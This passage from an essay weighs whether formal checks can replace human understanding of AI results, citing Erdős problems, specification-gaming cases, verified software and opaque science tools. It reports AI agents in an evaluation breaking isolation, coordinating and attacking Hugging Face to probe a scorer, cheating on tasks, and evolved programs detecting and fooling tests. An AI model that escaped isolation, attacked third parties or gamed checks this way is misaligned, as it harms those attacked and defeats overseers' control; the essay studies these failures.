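In a larger Google DeepMind study, *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026) ran an AI system called Aletheia on 700 of the open problems in December 2025. People could grade 200 of its promising answers as right or wrong. They found 63 technically correct, but only 13 of these answered the question Erdős had meant to ask. Most of the other 50 were correct for a different reading of some technical term, because nobody had given Aletheia the website's definitions. In some cases the website or Erdős had made a mistake.

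The solver's successes are concentrated where the problem statements are weakest, as the gap argument predicts, so the 79% figure doesn't mean that 79% of Erdős's problems are badly worded. Suppose that only 70 of the 700 have an easy misreading, and that the system solves 70% of those but 2% of the rest. It would then produce 49 answers to the wrong question and about 13 to the right one, so about 79% of its answers would be to the wrong question.

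Problem 75, the most difficult case, concerns infinite graphs that need uncountably many colours, although every finite part contains a large set of points with no links between them. Aletheia's proof was correct and not trivial, and the website had copied the problem accurately from one of Erdős's papers. Outside experts then discovered that Erdős had misstated the problem in that paper. The mathematicians who checked the proof had understood it without noticing the mistake.

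AI systems have also solved Erdős problems as intended, including some important ones. Quanta Magazine reports that on 1 August 2026 OpenAI announced solutions to three more, produced by a model called Astra.

### How people noticed

| Case | What first revealed the flaw |
|---|---|
| Krcah's second jumping score | A suspiciously good score |
| Feldt's aircraft | A suspiciously good score |
| Polygon with clustered corners | Not recorded |
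| Guards and doors | Reading the solution |
| Hidden functions | Not recorded |
| Tiling | A cheap test on other sizes |
| Erdős 124 | Comparing the statement with an earlier paper |
| Erdős 480 | Not recorded |
| Erdős 75 | Experts who knew the intended problem |

Reading the solution came first in only one of the six cases with a recorded answer, so people don't always have to understand a solution to notice that the problem is misposed. In the two Erdős cases with a known answer, the people who noticed knew a lot about the question. This supports the view that people can accept an unexplained answer if they understand what they asked.

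Nine cases can't show how often each method works. Lehman and colleagues chose their stories from 90 submissions for being surprising, and people can only report the exploits they notice. The table has no failures in use, partly because these were research projects and nobody applied the results. The Aletheia study is less selective because people graded a whole batch of answers. Feng and colleagues say that flawed or misread statements sometimes took considerable effort to diagnose, and that formal verification can't help with this.

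### Lakatos on correcting a theorem

The philosopher Imre Lakatos gave the best-known account of how a proof can help people correct a statement. *Proofs and Refutations*, which he first published in 1963 and 1964, is a dialogue between a teacher and his pupils about Euler's formula for solids with flat faces. According to the formula, the number of corners minus edges plus faces equals 2. For a cube, this is 8 − 12 + 6 = 2.

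The teacher presents a proof in three steps:

1. Imagine that the solid's surface is made of rubber. Remove one face and stretch the rest flat. The total should now be 1.
2. Draw diagonals until every face is a triangle. Each diagonal adds one edge and one face, so the total doesn't change.
3. Remove triangles from the outside, one at a time. This takes away either an edge and a face, or two edges, a corner and a face, so the total again stays the same. The last triangle gives 3 − 3 + 1 = 1.

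A pupil then offers a cube with a smaller cube-shaped hole inside it, which gives 16 − 24 + 12 = 4. Some pupils say this isn't a real polyhedron. Others would limit the theorem to a safe set of solids, such as convex ones. Lakatos prefers to find the step that fails and make it a condition of the theorem. The hollow cube has two separate surfaces, so you can't remove one face and stretch the rest flat. The corrected theorem covers solids whose surface can be flattened this way, including many that aren't convex. Later counterexamples force the class to add more conditions.

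The pupil could discover that the theorem was false just by counting, but the class needed the proof to decide what the theorem should say instead. Similarly, Krcah and Feldt noticed a problem from a score, then found what to repair by looking more closely.

Lakatos's example differs from a misposed problem with a certified answer, because a checker would have rejected the teacher's proof at the first step. But reading a valid proof can also help expose a flaw in the problem. Anyone who follows the argument for Problem 124 can see that it depends on the 1s, and may ask whether Erdős meant to include them.

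### Looking for flaws on purpose

Supporters of checking can reply that an optimiser's ability to find loopholes is useful. People can run the optimiser on a draft specification, examine the results, fix the specification and repeat until the answers are sensible. Many known exploits are easy to recognise. For example, GenProg, a program that repairs software, changed a faulty sorting program to return an empty list, which passed the tests.

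Researchers already use search in this way. Feldt's work on the aircraft led him to propose using evolution to test software. Tao told Google DeepMind (2026) that mathematicians can now quickly test a proposed inequality for counterexamples. He expects people to run such tools routinely on new conjectures, though he warns that failing to find a counterexample is far from proof.

The method still requires someone to recognise an exploit. If people had a complete formal test for unintended solutions, they would add it to the specification. Without one, they can ask the optimiser for accepted solutions that fail some partial test, or look at the solutions that take the least effort themselves. They can also try a weak solver first, and recheck any statement that it proves quickly but experts consider hard.

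Fixing a flawed problem doesn't always work. William Punch worked with physicists to find low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms. The algorithm put all the atoms at the same point, which the physicists' energy model allowed. They corrected the model, and the next results broke another physical law. The physicists then ended the collaboration.

Charles Ofria worked with digital organisms, which are small programs that copy themselves. He wanted to remove any mutant that copied itself faster than its parent, so he measured each mutant in a separate test environment. The organisms evolved to stop copying when they received the test's inputs. When he made those inputs match those of the normal environment, the organisms evolved to use their faster methods only some of the time, so some of them still passed the test. He finally solved the problem by comparing each organism's actual copying rate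 with that of its ancestors.

People can expect to finish repairing a specification only if each repair creates fewer than one new loophole on average. If a specification has 10 loopholes and each repair creates 0.2 new ones on average, they will need about 10 / (1 − 0.2) = 12.5 repairs. If each repair creates 0.5, they will need about 20.

Researchers can reduce the number of new loopholes by making the score conservative. One of AlphaEvolve's tasks was to find the largest sofa that can be moved round a corner in a corridor. A program that checked the sofa's position only at certain moments might accept one that passed through a wall between those moments. Georgiev and colleagues counted only the parts of the sofa that they could prove stayed inside the corridor throughout. AlphaEvolve then came within 0.02% of the best possible area.

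People can also write the formal statement themselves, as Boris Alexeev did in work on Erdős Problem 367 "to guard against AI exploits", according to Feedbagel's *AI-Assisted Mathematical Problem Solving*. This prevents an AI from proving an easier statement of its own, but it would not have corrected Erdős's mistake in Problem 75. *Evolving Local Corrections for Global Constructions in Combinatorics* (2026) also leaves it to mathematicians to make sure that the score reflects the intended mathematics.

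### When the solution is too long to read

Both sides rely on people being able to recognise an exploit. If a specification has 10 loopholes and people have a 95% chance of recognising each exploit, they have about a 60% chance of catching all 10. If the solutions are so hard to read that the chance of recognising each exploit falls to 50%, the chance of catching all 10 is about 0.1%. People stop repairing the specification when they see nothing wrong, either because the solution is genuine or because they have missed the exploit.

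The known exploits may be short mainly because people notice short ones. An optimiser that prefers short solutions will also find short exploits first, and each repair to the problem removes one. An exploit only has to be easier to find than the genuine solution. If the shortest genuine proof has a million lines, the optimiser could return a 100,000-line exploit instead, which would be harder to recognise than an empty list.

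Lakatos's method also fails if nobody can follow the proof, but a program can still carry out a small part of the method. It can determine which of a theorem's conditions a formal proof uses, even if the proof is too long for anyone to read. If the proof never uses a condition, people can ask why the theorem includes it. The program can't determine whether a condition is missing.

A suspicious score is still a useful warning when a solution is unreadable, if people know roughly what score to expect. Feldt knew that landing an aircraft should be hard. Users of an AI much more capable than themselves would expect surprisingly good results, so they would find it harder to tell which were too good. Simple independent tests also still work. For example, people could run the tiling program on new sizes without reading its code. But such a test needs an answer that people can try out, which an abstract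 theorem may not provide.

Problem 75 would probably have passed all of these tests. The proof wasn't suspiciously easy, and there was nothing to run. The experts found the flaw because they knew what Erdős had meant to ask, and they could have found it even if the proof had been too long to read.

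## Effects the check does not cover

A result can have harmful side effects even if people have stated exactly what they want and the proof is valid. The harm can come from physics or software beneath the model, from the result's use in the world, or from the search that produced it.

### A circuit that used more than its wiring

*An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* (Thompson, 1997) describes an evolutionary algorithm that designed a circuit directly on a real chip. Thompson used a 10 × 10 corner of the chip's 64 × 64 array of logic cells. Software could change what each cell computed and which neighbours it took signals from.

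The circuit had to distinguish a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone, ideally by putting out 5 volts for one and 0 volts for the other. An engineer would normally time the tones with a clock, but Thompson didn't provide one. Each cell reacts in less than 5 nanoseconds, while even the faster tone takes 100,000 nanoseconds to repeat. The algorithm tried 50 candidates per generation on the chip and scored each by how much its average output differed between the two tones. After 5,000 generations, which took two to three weeks, the best circuit appeared to work perfectly.

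Thompson then looked for the cells that the circuit needed. He traced every path of wires and cells that led to the output, and these paths included only about half of the circuit. Next, a program fixed the output of one cell after another at a constant value and kept each change that did no damage. Only 32 cells mattered, and some of them had no path to the output. Fixing one of these cells still badly disrupted the circuit. Thompson suspects that such cells affect their neighbours through the power supply or electromagnetic coupling.

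An engineer who simplified the circuit from its wiring diagram would have removed these cells and broken it. A checker that modeled the chip as pure logic would also treat the cells as irrelevant, because in that model a cell with no path to the output can't affect it. Such a checker would probably have rejected Thompson's circuit, which relied on effects outside the model. But the same effects might still disturb a circuit that passed the check when it ran on real silicon.

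The experiment somewhat supports Bob's worry, in Yudkowsky's dialogue, that a sealed AI could influence radio waves. Thompson's algorithm had no model of electromagnetism, but it exploited unintended physical effects because it tested candidates on real hardware. A solver that only manipulates formulas gets no feedback from hardware.

The goal didn't include temperature, and the circuit worked perfectly only within the ten-degree range to which the chip had been exposed during evolution. Thompson discovered this by warming the chip with a 60-watt light bulb and cooling it by opening the laboratory windows. When he moved the circuit to another part of the same chip, its score fell by about 7%, and it took another 100 generations of evolution to restore perfect performance. He planned to evolve later circuits on about ten chips at once, at different temperatures and supply voltages.

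Nobody could fully explain how the circuit worked, but simple tests still revealed its limits. Thompson knew which tests to run because he knew that the properties of electronic components vary with temperature and from chip to chip. He could use this general knowledge of circuits without understanding this one.

### Bugs at the edges of verified software

A proof about a program also depends on the software around the program. *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) examined IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three research systems with machine-checked proofs. Each stores copies of data on several computers and has to keep the copies consistent when messages arrive late or a computer crashes. The study found 16 bugs, most of them in the *shim layer*, the unverified code that connects a verified program to the network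 and the operating system.

| Location | Bugs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Shim layer | 11 | Verdi assumed that it would always receive a whole request at once, and crashed when it received part of one |
| Verification tools | 3 | If the prover crashed, one of IronFleet's tools reported that the program had passed |
| Specification | 2 | IronFleet's specification allowed the system to carry out the same request twice |
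| Verified protocols | 0 | |

IronFleet's developers disputed that their specification had a bug. They said they had known about the missing guarantee, and that the application could remove duplicate requests itself. But a programmer who assumed the guarantee was there could build a counter that sometimes counted one click twice.

Fonseca and colleagues spent more than eight months searching specifically for bugs in the protocols, the rules by which the computers coordinate. They found none, whereas a year of bug reports for four widely used unverified systems included 12 such bugs. The comparison is rough because the unverified systems are much larger and have far more users. In *Empirical Study on the Correctness of, Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, a post to a mailing list for safety engineers, Jones (2017) objected that a fair test would give each method of checking software the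 same resources and see which produced the most reliable system. *Lessons from Formally Verified Deployed Software Systems* (Huang, Ebersold and colleagues, 2023) reports that experts still disagree considerably about whether building software with machine-checked proofs is practical.

Tests of compilers gave a similar result. In 2011 researchers described Csmith, a tool that generates random C programs and looks for compilers that translate them wrongly. By then they had reported 325 bugs to compiler developers, including 79 in GCC and 202 in LLVM, two of the most widely used compilers.

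One of the compilers tested with Csmith was CompCert, which has a machine-checked proof that most of its translation preserves a program's meaning. The tests found six bugs in CompCert's unverified first stage that silently produced wrong code. One made CompCert treat −1 as greater than 1. Another problem came from CompCert's formal description of a processor, which left out a limit on the size of a number in an instruction. The program that processed CompCert's output rejected the oversized numbers, so they did no harm.

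Every other compiler tested had bugs in its middle stages, which rewrite programs to make them faster. The researchers found none in CompCert's middle stages, which are verified. CompCert's main developer then extended the proof to more of the first stage. By early 2011, after about six years of processor time, CompCert's development version was the only tested compiler that Csmith could not get to produce wrong code.

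In both studies the proofs held for the parts they covered, and the faults were in the assumptions and code around them. Such faults are easier to test for because the surrounding code is often small. In the distributed systems it was typically a few hundred lines, and tests that Fonseca and colleagues aimed at it can detect 13 of the 16 bugs. Even a perfect understanding of the verified protocols wouldn't have exposed the bugs, because the protocols were correct. Fonseca and colleagues found them by testing the systems and by reading the code to question its assumptions. This required them to understand how networks behave, but not to follow the proofs.

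These bugs were accidental, but a hostile AI could deliberately supply a verified program that meets its specification and also triggers a fault in the surrounding code.

### A drug that changed its crystals

Chemists designed the drug ritonavir to block an enzyme that HIV needs to make infectious copies of itself. The company Abbott began selling it in capsules in 1996, when its chemists knew of only one crystal form of the drug. In 1998 some batches failed a routine test because the drug no longer dissolved properly. The same molecules had begun to pack into a second crystal form, which was more stable and much less soluble, so patients would have absorbed less of the drug. Abbott withdrew the capsules, and patients had to take an unpleasant liquid version until a new capsule was ready.

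The molecule still blocked the enzyme, as its designers intended. Knowing exactly how it fitted into the enzyme would have given no one a reason to expect the second crystal form, though someone who knew about crystals in general might have looked for one. Drug companies now routinely search for alternative crystal forms.

Abbott had made about 240 batches before the problem appeared. If each batch had the same independent chance of failing, 240 successes would show, with 95% confidence, only that the chance was below about 1 in 80. But the batches weren't independent, because a tiny crystal of the second form can make other molecules pack in the same way. After that form appeared, factories exposed to it had trouble making the first form at all, so the earlier successes were weak evidence about later batches.

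People can limit this kind of harm with a *staged release*, supplying a product to a few users first and to more only if nothing goes wrong. Suppose a product injures one user in 10,000. A first stage with 1,000 users has about a 10% chance of revealing the problem, and one with 30,000 has about a 95% chance. This works without any theory of why the injury occurs, but someone has to look for injuries of that kind, and the stage has to last long enough for them to appear. Ritonavir's second form, for example, took two years to appear. A staged release offers little protection against something that spreads by itself, like an engineered microbe, because even the first stage may be too large.

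### Penalties for unspecified change

Since nobody can list every harmful side effect in advance, some researchers have proposed penalising an AI for changing the world more than its task requires. The AI would maximise

task score − λ × impact,

where λ is a number that sets how heavily change counts. This could suit a human-blind system, because some measures of impact don't refer to what people value.

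Victoria Krakovna and colleagues at DeepMind proposed a measure called *relative reachability* in 2018. It counts the situations that the AI's actions have put out of reach, compared with a baseline such as the world as it would have been if the AI had done nothing. In a world with N possible situations, the measure is

impact = (1/N) × Σ max(R₀(s) − R(s), 0),

where R₀(s) is how easily the AI could reach situation s from the baseline, and R(s) is how easily it can reach s now. In the simplest version both are 1 if the situation is reachable and 0 if it isn't.

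Suppose a robot moves a box in a room with a vase. The box can be on the left or the right, and the vase can be whole or broken, so there are four situations. If the robot moves the box and can move it back, it can still reach all four, and the impact is 0. If it breaks the vase, it can no longer reach the two with a whole vase, so the impact is 2/4, or 0.5, without anyone having to tell the robot that vases matter.

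Alexander Turner and colleagues proposed a different measure, *attainable utility preservation*. The AI receives n auxiliary goals, which can be chosen at random, and the measure is the average change in how well it could achieve them:

impact = (1/n) × Σ |Qᵢ(action) − Qᵢ(doing nothing)|,

where Qᵢ is the score the AI could expect on goal i. Suppose there are two goals, on which the robot could score 5 and 4 if it did nothing. If picking up a master key would raise the first score to 8 and leave the second unchanged, the impact is (3 + 0)/2 = 1.5. Relative reachability would be 0, because the robot has lost no options. Turner's measure also counts gains because an AI that acquires money, access or computing power can usually achieve more of almost any goal, including harmful ones.

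Both measures depend on the baseline. If the baseline is the world as it was at the start, the AI has an incentive to stop people from changing anything. If the baseline is a world in which the AI never acted, and every difference adds to the penalty, the AI has an incentive to reverse its own good effects. For example, a robot that had collected its reward for stopping a leak could reduce its penalty by letting the water out again. Comparing each action with doing nothing at that moment removes this incentive, but it can miss delayed effects unless the AI's model predicts far enough ahead.

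Setting λ is also difficult. If λ is too low, the penalty prevents little, and if it is too high, the AI does nothing. Many useful results are supposed to have large effects, such as a malaria vaccine that would change the lives of hundreds of millions of people, and neither formula distinguishes these from harmful changes of the same size. People can exempt the effects they want, but they have to specify them first. Researchers have tested both measures mainly in small simulated worlds, where such choices are easier.

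A gatekeeper could require a proof that a design's impact stays below some limit, but the proof would cover only effects that the world model includes. In principle, a penalty for irreversible change would have applied to ritonavir, since factories temporarily lost the ability to make the first crystal form. But a model built in 1996 wouldn't have contained the second form, so the calculated impact would have been zero. Penalties can therefore help only with effects that the model includes but the specification omits.

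### An attack during an evaluation

An AI can also do damage while searching for a result, before there is anything to check. In July 2026, while OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws, some of the models attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR, which evaluates AI systems, sent two researchers to investigate, along with one from Redwood Research.

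According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work in isolation found a way to communicate, and about 700 of them took part in the attack. An agent here is one run of a model working on one task. The attack seemed mainly aimed at learning how the automatic scorer worked, rather than stealing the answers.

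Some of the tasks were unintentionally impossible. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that no OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and that these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed. Most of the agents had already got the right answers by cheating, but they expected the scorer to check how they got them. OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't check this, so the attack gained them no points.

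The answer to each task was a short piece of data, and neither a program that checked it perfectly nor a person who studied it could have detected anything about the attack. The agents' written reasoning was much more informative. METR found that agents joined the attack even though they recognised that it was outside their assigned tasks.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI also missed some earlier warnings and failed to act on others. OpenAI says an internal team had noticed unauthorised messages and internet access in late May, but the leaders who handled a related security incident in July didn't know how significant the messages were. This supports Shah's argument that people lose something important when they give up oversight of a system's reasoning, though oversight only helps if someone acts on what it reveals.

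The agents were general-purpose models rather than human-blind systems. They had reduced safeguards and access to shared software, and their task was to break into programs. The incident is therefore weak evidence about a theorem prover on a sealed computer. It also doesn't refute the argument for checking, which assumes that nothing from the AI reaches the world except results the checker accepts. That assumption failed here, and OpenAI mostly responded by trying to make it hold, with stricter isolation, less internet access and more monitoring of the models' reasoning.

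Even a restricted system would often be given impossible tasks, because people often can't tell in advance whether a conjecture has a proof or whether a design can meet its specification. It therefore matters how failures are scored. Financiarul's *Agenții OpenAI ar fi atacat Hugging Face* (2026), relaying a report in Fortune, describes an analysis in which the computer scientist Brad Knox and two co-authors found that an agent that couldn't answer received the same failing grade whether it admitted this or was caught cheating. Knox thinks this was probably one reason for the agents' behaviour.

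Suppose a solved task earns 1 point and every failure earns 0. For an agent that can't solve the task honestly, any chance of cheating unnoticed makes cheating worthwhile. If admitting failure earned 0.2 points and detected cheating scored −1, cheating would be worthwhile only if the chance of escaping detection were above 60%. But an evaluation that checks only the answer can't detect cheating that produces a correct one, so the penalty would have no effect on such cheating unless developers also monitored how the agent worked.

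## Using results nobody understands in science and mathematics

Critics of relying on checks also claim that people who don't understand why a result holds can't reuse it or judge whether it matters. Scientists and mathematicians have worked with unexplained machine results for several years, and their experience supports each claim only in part.

### Understanding as an ability

The philosopher Henk de Regt treats understanding as a skill. In *Understanding Scientific Understanding* (2017), he argues that scientists understand a phenomenon when they can explain it with a theory that fits the evidence, doesn't contradict itself and is *intelligible* to them. A theory is intelligible to scientists if they can see roughly what follows from it without an exact calculation. One of his examples is the theory that a gas consists of moving molecules. Someone who knows this theory can tell that heating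 the gas in a sealed container raises its pressure, because the molecules move faster and hit the walls harder and more often.

Kevin Buzzard describes a similar ability in mathematics. If someone told him that 131 × 137 is four million, he would know without a calculator that it was wrong, because two odd numbers can't have an even product. He told Fortune (2026) that understanding a result means making it fit in your brain so well that you could regenerate it from the idea.

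By de Regt's standard, a system that nobody can reason about in this way gives scientists predictions but no understanding. The philosopher Emily Sullivan thinks opacity is usually the wrong thing to worry about. In *Understanding from Machine Learning Models* (2022), she argues that an opaque model can help scientists understand a phenomenon if good evidence connects the model to it. She calls a lack of such evidence *link uncertainty*. Doctors already know that a mole's appearance can indicate skin cancer, so a program that detects the disease in photographs has a strong link to it even if nobody can follow the program's reasoning. Other researchers claimed that a program could guess people's sexual orientation from photographs of their faces. No established science connects the two, and the program may have relied on hairstyles or glasses, so even its correct guesses do little to explain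 sexual orientation.

Writing about medical AI in 2021, Juan Durán and Karin Jongsma argue that the process behind an opaque system's results has to be reliable for a doctor to be justified in believing them. Evidence of reliability can come from tests of the software, its record in use, experts' knowledge of the field, and checks that small changes to the input don't cause large changes in the results. They add that a doctor may be right to believe a recommendation and still have moral reasons not to follow it. These accounts mostly address different questions, since a doctor could meet Durán and Jongsma's standard for trusting a diagnosis without meeting de Regt's standard for understanding the disease.

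The anthropologist Lisa Messeri and the psychologist Molly Crockett warned in *Nature* in 2024 that scientists who use AI may believe they understand a phenomenon better than they do. They may also believe they are considering every hypothesis when they are considering only those that AI tools can test. In a related study in 2016, the psychologists Steven Sloman and Nathaniel Rabb told people about invented natural phenomena. People who heard that scientists could explain a phenomenon rated their own understanding of it higher than people who heard that scientists couldn't, although neither group received an explanation. Messeri and Crockett based their warning on this kind of research and did not measure the effect in scientists who use AI.

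Terence Tao has suggested a test that would expose such an illusion. He told a Stanford symposium that the right measure of a proof is whether someone can give a talk about it and take questions (The Stanford Daily, *Stanford symposium brings together Fields medalists and AI researchers*, 2026).

### Protein shapes without a theory of folding

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, which largely determines what the protein does. Measuring that shape can take months or years. In 2020 DeepMind entered AlphaFold 2 in a contest to predict protein shapes that had been measured but kept secret. Its median error in the position of the chain was 0.96 ångströms, compared with 2.8 for the next best method. An ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre, and 0.96 ångströms is less than the width of a carbon atom. AlphaFold predicts the final shape but not the steps by which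 the chain reaches it, and biologists still have no general theory of those steps.

They use the predictions every day anyway. Since 2022 a free database has offered predicted shapes for more than 200 million proteins, and biologists consult it to decide which experiments to run. Crystallographers, who work out shapes by scattering X-rays from crystals, use the predictions as first guesses. They need a good guess because their detectors record how bright the scattered rays are but lose other information, which it helps them recover. In 2023 Tom Terwilliger and colleagues tried AlphaFold's predictions on 215 structures and obtained a largely correct model for 87% of them. The X-ray data then showed where each guess was wrong.

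The predictions can mislead people who don't have such data. AlphaFold gives a confidence score for each part of a structure, and this score is usually a good guide. But in another study, Terwilliger and colleagues found serious errors in about a tenth of the predictions with the highest confidence. Some proteins switch between two shapes, and Devlina Chakravarty and Lauren Porter reported in 2022 that 94% of AlphaFold 2's predictions for such proteins captured only one of the two known shapes.

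AlphaFold 3 also predicts how proteins bind to other molecules. Matthew Masters, Amr Mahmoud and Markus Lill tested it on a protein that holds the molecule ATP in a pocket. On a computer, they replaced the amino acids lining the pocket with glycine, the smallest amino acid, which removed most of what holds ATP in place. In another test, they replaced them with a bulky amino acid that fills the pocket. AlphaFold 3 still tended to put the ATP where it had been. It had apparently learned where ATP usually goes in proteins of this kind without learning enough about the forces that keep it there.

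To design this test, Masters and colleagues needed to understand how molecules bind, but not AlphaFold's internal calculations. A biologist who uses a prediction for a familiar protein has good evidence that the method works, but someone who designs a new protein may be working under conditions where it fails. Sullivan's distinction fits this case well because the evidence linking AlphaFold to real proteins is strong for some uses and weak for others.

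By 2026 AlphaFold 2 was a standard tool, and developers of its successors were competing mostly on drug design. Isomorphic Labs, a sister company of Google DeepMind, reported in February that its new system was more than twice as accurate as AlphaFold 3 on a hard test of how proteins bind to drug-like molecules. It didn't publish the method, so outsiders can judge the system only by its results.

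### The crystals that GNoME proposed

In 2023 Google DeepMind published the results of GNoME, a system that searches for new crystals. Neural networks propose crystals and estimate their energies, and a standard quantum calculation tests the promising ones. A crystal passes if it has less energy than any mixture of other crystals made from the same atoms, because such a crystal has no tendency to break down into them.

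Suppose a proposed crystal has an energy of −1.00 units per atom, and the best mixture of known crystals has −0.95. The proposed crystal passes because its energy is lower. But if the search then finds another arrangement of the same atoms at −1.10, the first crystal fails. This is why GNoME's results include two very different numbers. About 2.2 million crystals passed when compared only with those already in the databases, and about 381,000 remained when they were also compared with each other.

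Anthony Cheetham and Ram Seshadri, materials scientists at the University of California, Santa Barbara, examined part of the published list in 2024. They found little evidence of compounds that were new, credible and useful all at once. Many entries were small variations on known compounds. More than 18,000 contained scarce radioactive elements such as promethium, so they are unlikely to have a practical use. Cheetham and Seshadri still expected the list to contain some striking compounds. DeepMind had reported that other laboratories had independently made 736 of the crystals.

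The stability test did not measure whether the crystals would be useful to anyone. Cheetham and Seshadri judged that from their knowledge of chemistry and of how people use materials. An explanation of why GNoME had proposed a particular crystal would have helped them very little. The episode therefore supports a weaker claim than the one the critics make, which is that judging a result's relevance requires knowledge of the field and of people's purposes.

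Another problem is that the calculation gives every atom a fixed place in a repeating pattern, while in real crystals similar elements often swap places at random. A "new" ordered crystal may therefore be a known disordered one. An automated laboratory in California announced in 2023 that it had made 41 new materials in 17 days. Robert Palgrave, Leslie Schoop and colleagues re-examined its data and concluded that the laboratory had made no new materials, and that about two-thirds of the claimed successes were probably known disordered compounds. The showcase material from Microsoft's MatterGen, a later system that generates crystals to specification, also closely matched a disordered compound that chemists had described in 1972.

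The shortage is now mostly of tested materials, and researchers have responded by putting more effort into making and measuring materials. Ekin Dogus Cubuk, who helped lead the GNoME work, co-founded a company in 2025 that tests AI proposals in its own laboratories, and Google DeepMind announced an automated materials laboratory in Britain for 2026.

### The 722 manuscripts

Mathematicians faced a similar surplus on 6 October 2026, when OpenAI released 722 manuscripts written largely by an unreleased model. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI grouped them into 372 families of results. Subjects range from algebra and geometry to theoretical computer science. Kiến Thức's *Nhà toán học hàng đầu phải giấu ý tưởng* says the model had tried about 4,000 problems and solved about 9% of them, though its count of solutions differs slightly from OpenAI's.

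Some of the results impressed experts. Roberts reports in *‘Breathtaking’, ‘devastating’: Mathematics reels after new OpenAI release* that Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers University said a human author of one proof would have won "an instant Fields Medal". OpenAI's release included a proof of the *quasi-Riemann hypothesis*, a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis.

OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day. One contained a sign error, and the other two relied on a construction that the error had invalidated. The mathematician Melissa Lee writes in Information Age (2026) that OpenAI also amended several papers whose mistakes had invalidated their results. OpenAI said that it had formalised the main results of 300 of the 719 remaining manuscripts in Lean, which leaves 419, or 58%, without a machine check.

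The withdrawals show how an error spreads when people build on unchecked results. A sound check of each result would remove almost all of this risk without making the results easier to understand.

Experts found some of the papers unintelligible. A senior colleague of Lee's tried to read a solution to one of his favourite problems and told her that as a journal editor he would have put it "straight into the bin". Kiến Thức reported that Tao had not had time to read all the proofs of about a dozen results in his own field. If one expert needed a month to digest each manuscript, all 719 in the release would take about 60 years.

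Tao describes the general problem in *Mathematics in the age of AI* (2026), which he published before the release. He divides problem solving into five stages. In the first three, someone finds a proof, verifies it and explains it clearly. In the last two, other mathematicians absorb it into their work, and it becomes part of the standard theory that students learn. AI has greatly accelerated the early stages, so he expects a backlog of proofs that haven't gone through the later ones.

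Better writing may not clear the backlog. Tao thinks an AI can make a proof so smooth that routine and difficult steps look equally easy. Human authors tend to leave signs of where they struggled, such as an apology or an unusually careful lemma, which help readers see where to slow down.

### Kim's shortcut

One of OpenAI's October results simplified the work of Dongryul Kim, a number theorist in London, by sparing him some technical difficulties. 72news.ru's *FT* (2026), which relays a November interview with Kim in the *Financial Times*, says that the result was a special case of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem about geometric spaces defined by polynomial equations. But the proof hadn't yet passed a check, and Kim said he didn't know whether anyone understood it. He thought it was good for mathematics that someone had solved the problem, but he found the situation very strange.

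Supporters of checking can point out that Kim used the theorem to simplify his work without having to know why it was true. Their opponents can reply that he had no way to confirm it himself, and that if the proof fails he will have to deal with the technical difficulties after all. A machine check would answer this objection, but it would not help Kim if his next problem needed a slightly different theorem, because he would have to know which parts of the proof he could change.

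### Using a theorem and extending its proof

A person can use a theorem as a sealed component if she knows exactly what it assumes and what it concludes. Mathematicians have even done this with statements that nobody had proved. In 1976 Lowell Schoenfeld showed what the Riemann hypothesis would imply about counting primes. If π(x) is the number of primes up to x, and li(x) is a standard formula that estimates it, then for every x from 2,657 upwards

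|π(x) − li(x)| < √x · ln(x) / 8π.

For x = 10^40, the formula gives about 1.1 × 10^38 primes, and Schoenfeld's limit on the error is about 3.7 × 10^20, so the error is less than one part in 10^17. Schoenfeld's argument assumes only that the hypothesis is true, so the machine-checked proof of 2026 makes his limit a theorem without further work. Anyone can now use the limit without reading that proof.

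The user still has to keep track of assumptions. Computer scientists have proved many theorems that assume the *exponential time hypothesis*, a conjecture that certain logical puzzles can't be solved quickly. Hindustan Times reports that OpenAI announced a disproof of it on 26 October. If the disproof is right, those theorems remain valid, but they no longer rule out faster methods for the problems they concern. People can work out which theorems are affected by checking which ones assume the hypothesis, even if they can't follow the disproof.

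Extending a method requires more than checking its results. Lehalle (2026), in *When Proofs Are Abundant, What Is a Paper For?*, notes that one can prove Pythagoras' theorem by cutting up areas or by using similar triangles. A carpenter who needs the length of a diagonal can ignore the difference. But a proof that cuts up squares doesn't make it obvious whether the theorem also works for semicircles drawn on the triangle's three sides.

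The proof by similar triangles does. A line from the right angle, perpendicular to the longest side, splits the triangle into two smaller copies of itself. The longest sides of the copies are a and b, and the longest side of the original is c. If a shape keeps its proportions, its area grows with the square of its size, so the three triangles have areas ka², kb² and kc² for some number k. The two small triangles fill the large one, which means that

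ka² + kb² = kc².

Dividing by k gives Pythagoras' theorem. Someone who has followed this argument can see that k could stand for any shape, so the semicircles on the two short sides together have the same area as the one on the long side.

To make this sort of reuse easier, Lehalle suggests that authors divide a proof into lemmas and record which assumptions each one needs. They would also mark the weak steps, which keep the result from being stronger, and the strong steps, which other people could use elsewhere. A program could list the assumptions behind each lemma of a formal proof. But a proof can be divided in many ways, and Lehalle thinks authors use that choice to show readers where to look next. In September's Navier–Stokes case, the written argument differed from the one Lean had checked, so readers would also need to know which of the two they were extending.

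The history of algebra shows that how a result is proved can matter a great deal. In the 1820s Niels Henrik Abel proved that no general formula using roots solves equations of the fifth degree. A few years later Évariste Galois found a way to tell which equations can be solved using roots. For example, x⁵ − 2 = 0 can be solved this way, but x⁵ − x − 1 = 0 can't. Either man's work is enough to show that there is no general formula. But as *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) points out, mathematicians have largely forgotten Abel's original proof, while Galois's ideas transformed algebra.

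People can extend a machine's method if they understand it. The Decoder reports that mathematicians took the main technique from an AI solution to an Erdős problem and, within a week, adapted it to disprove another major conjecture. They first had to learn how the proof worked.

Someone who needed the semicircle version could also ask the AI for it and check the answer, so reuse depends less on understanding than the critics claim. But they would have to think of the request first, and people often learn what to ask by seeing how an argument works. The AI may also fail. If OpenAI's model solved only 9% of the problems it tried, a mathematician couldn't rely on it for a new theorem whenever an old one didn't quite apply.

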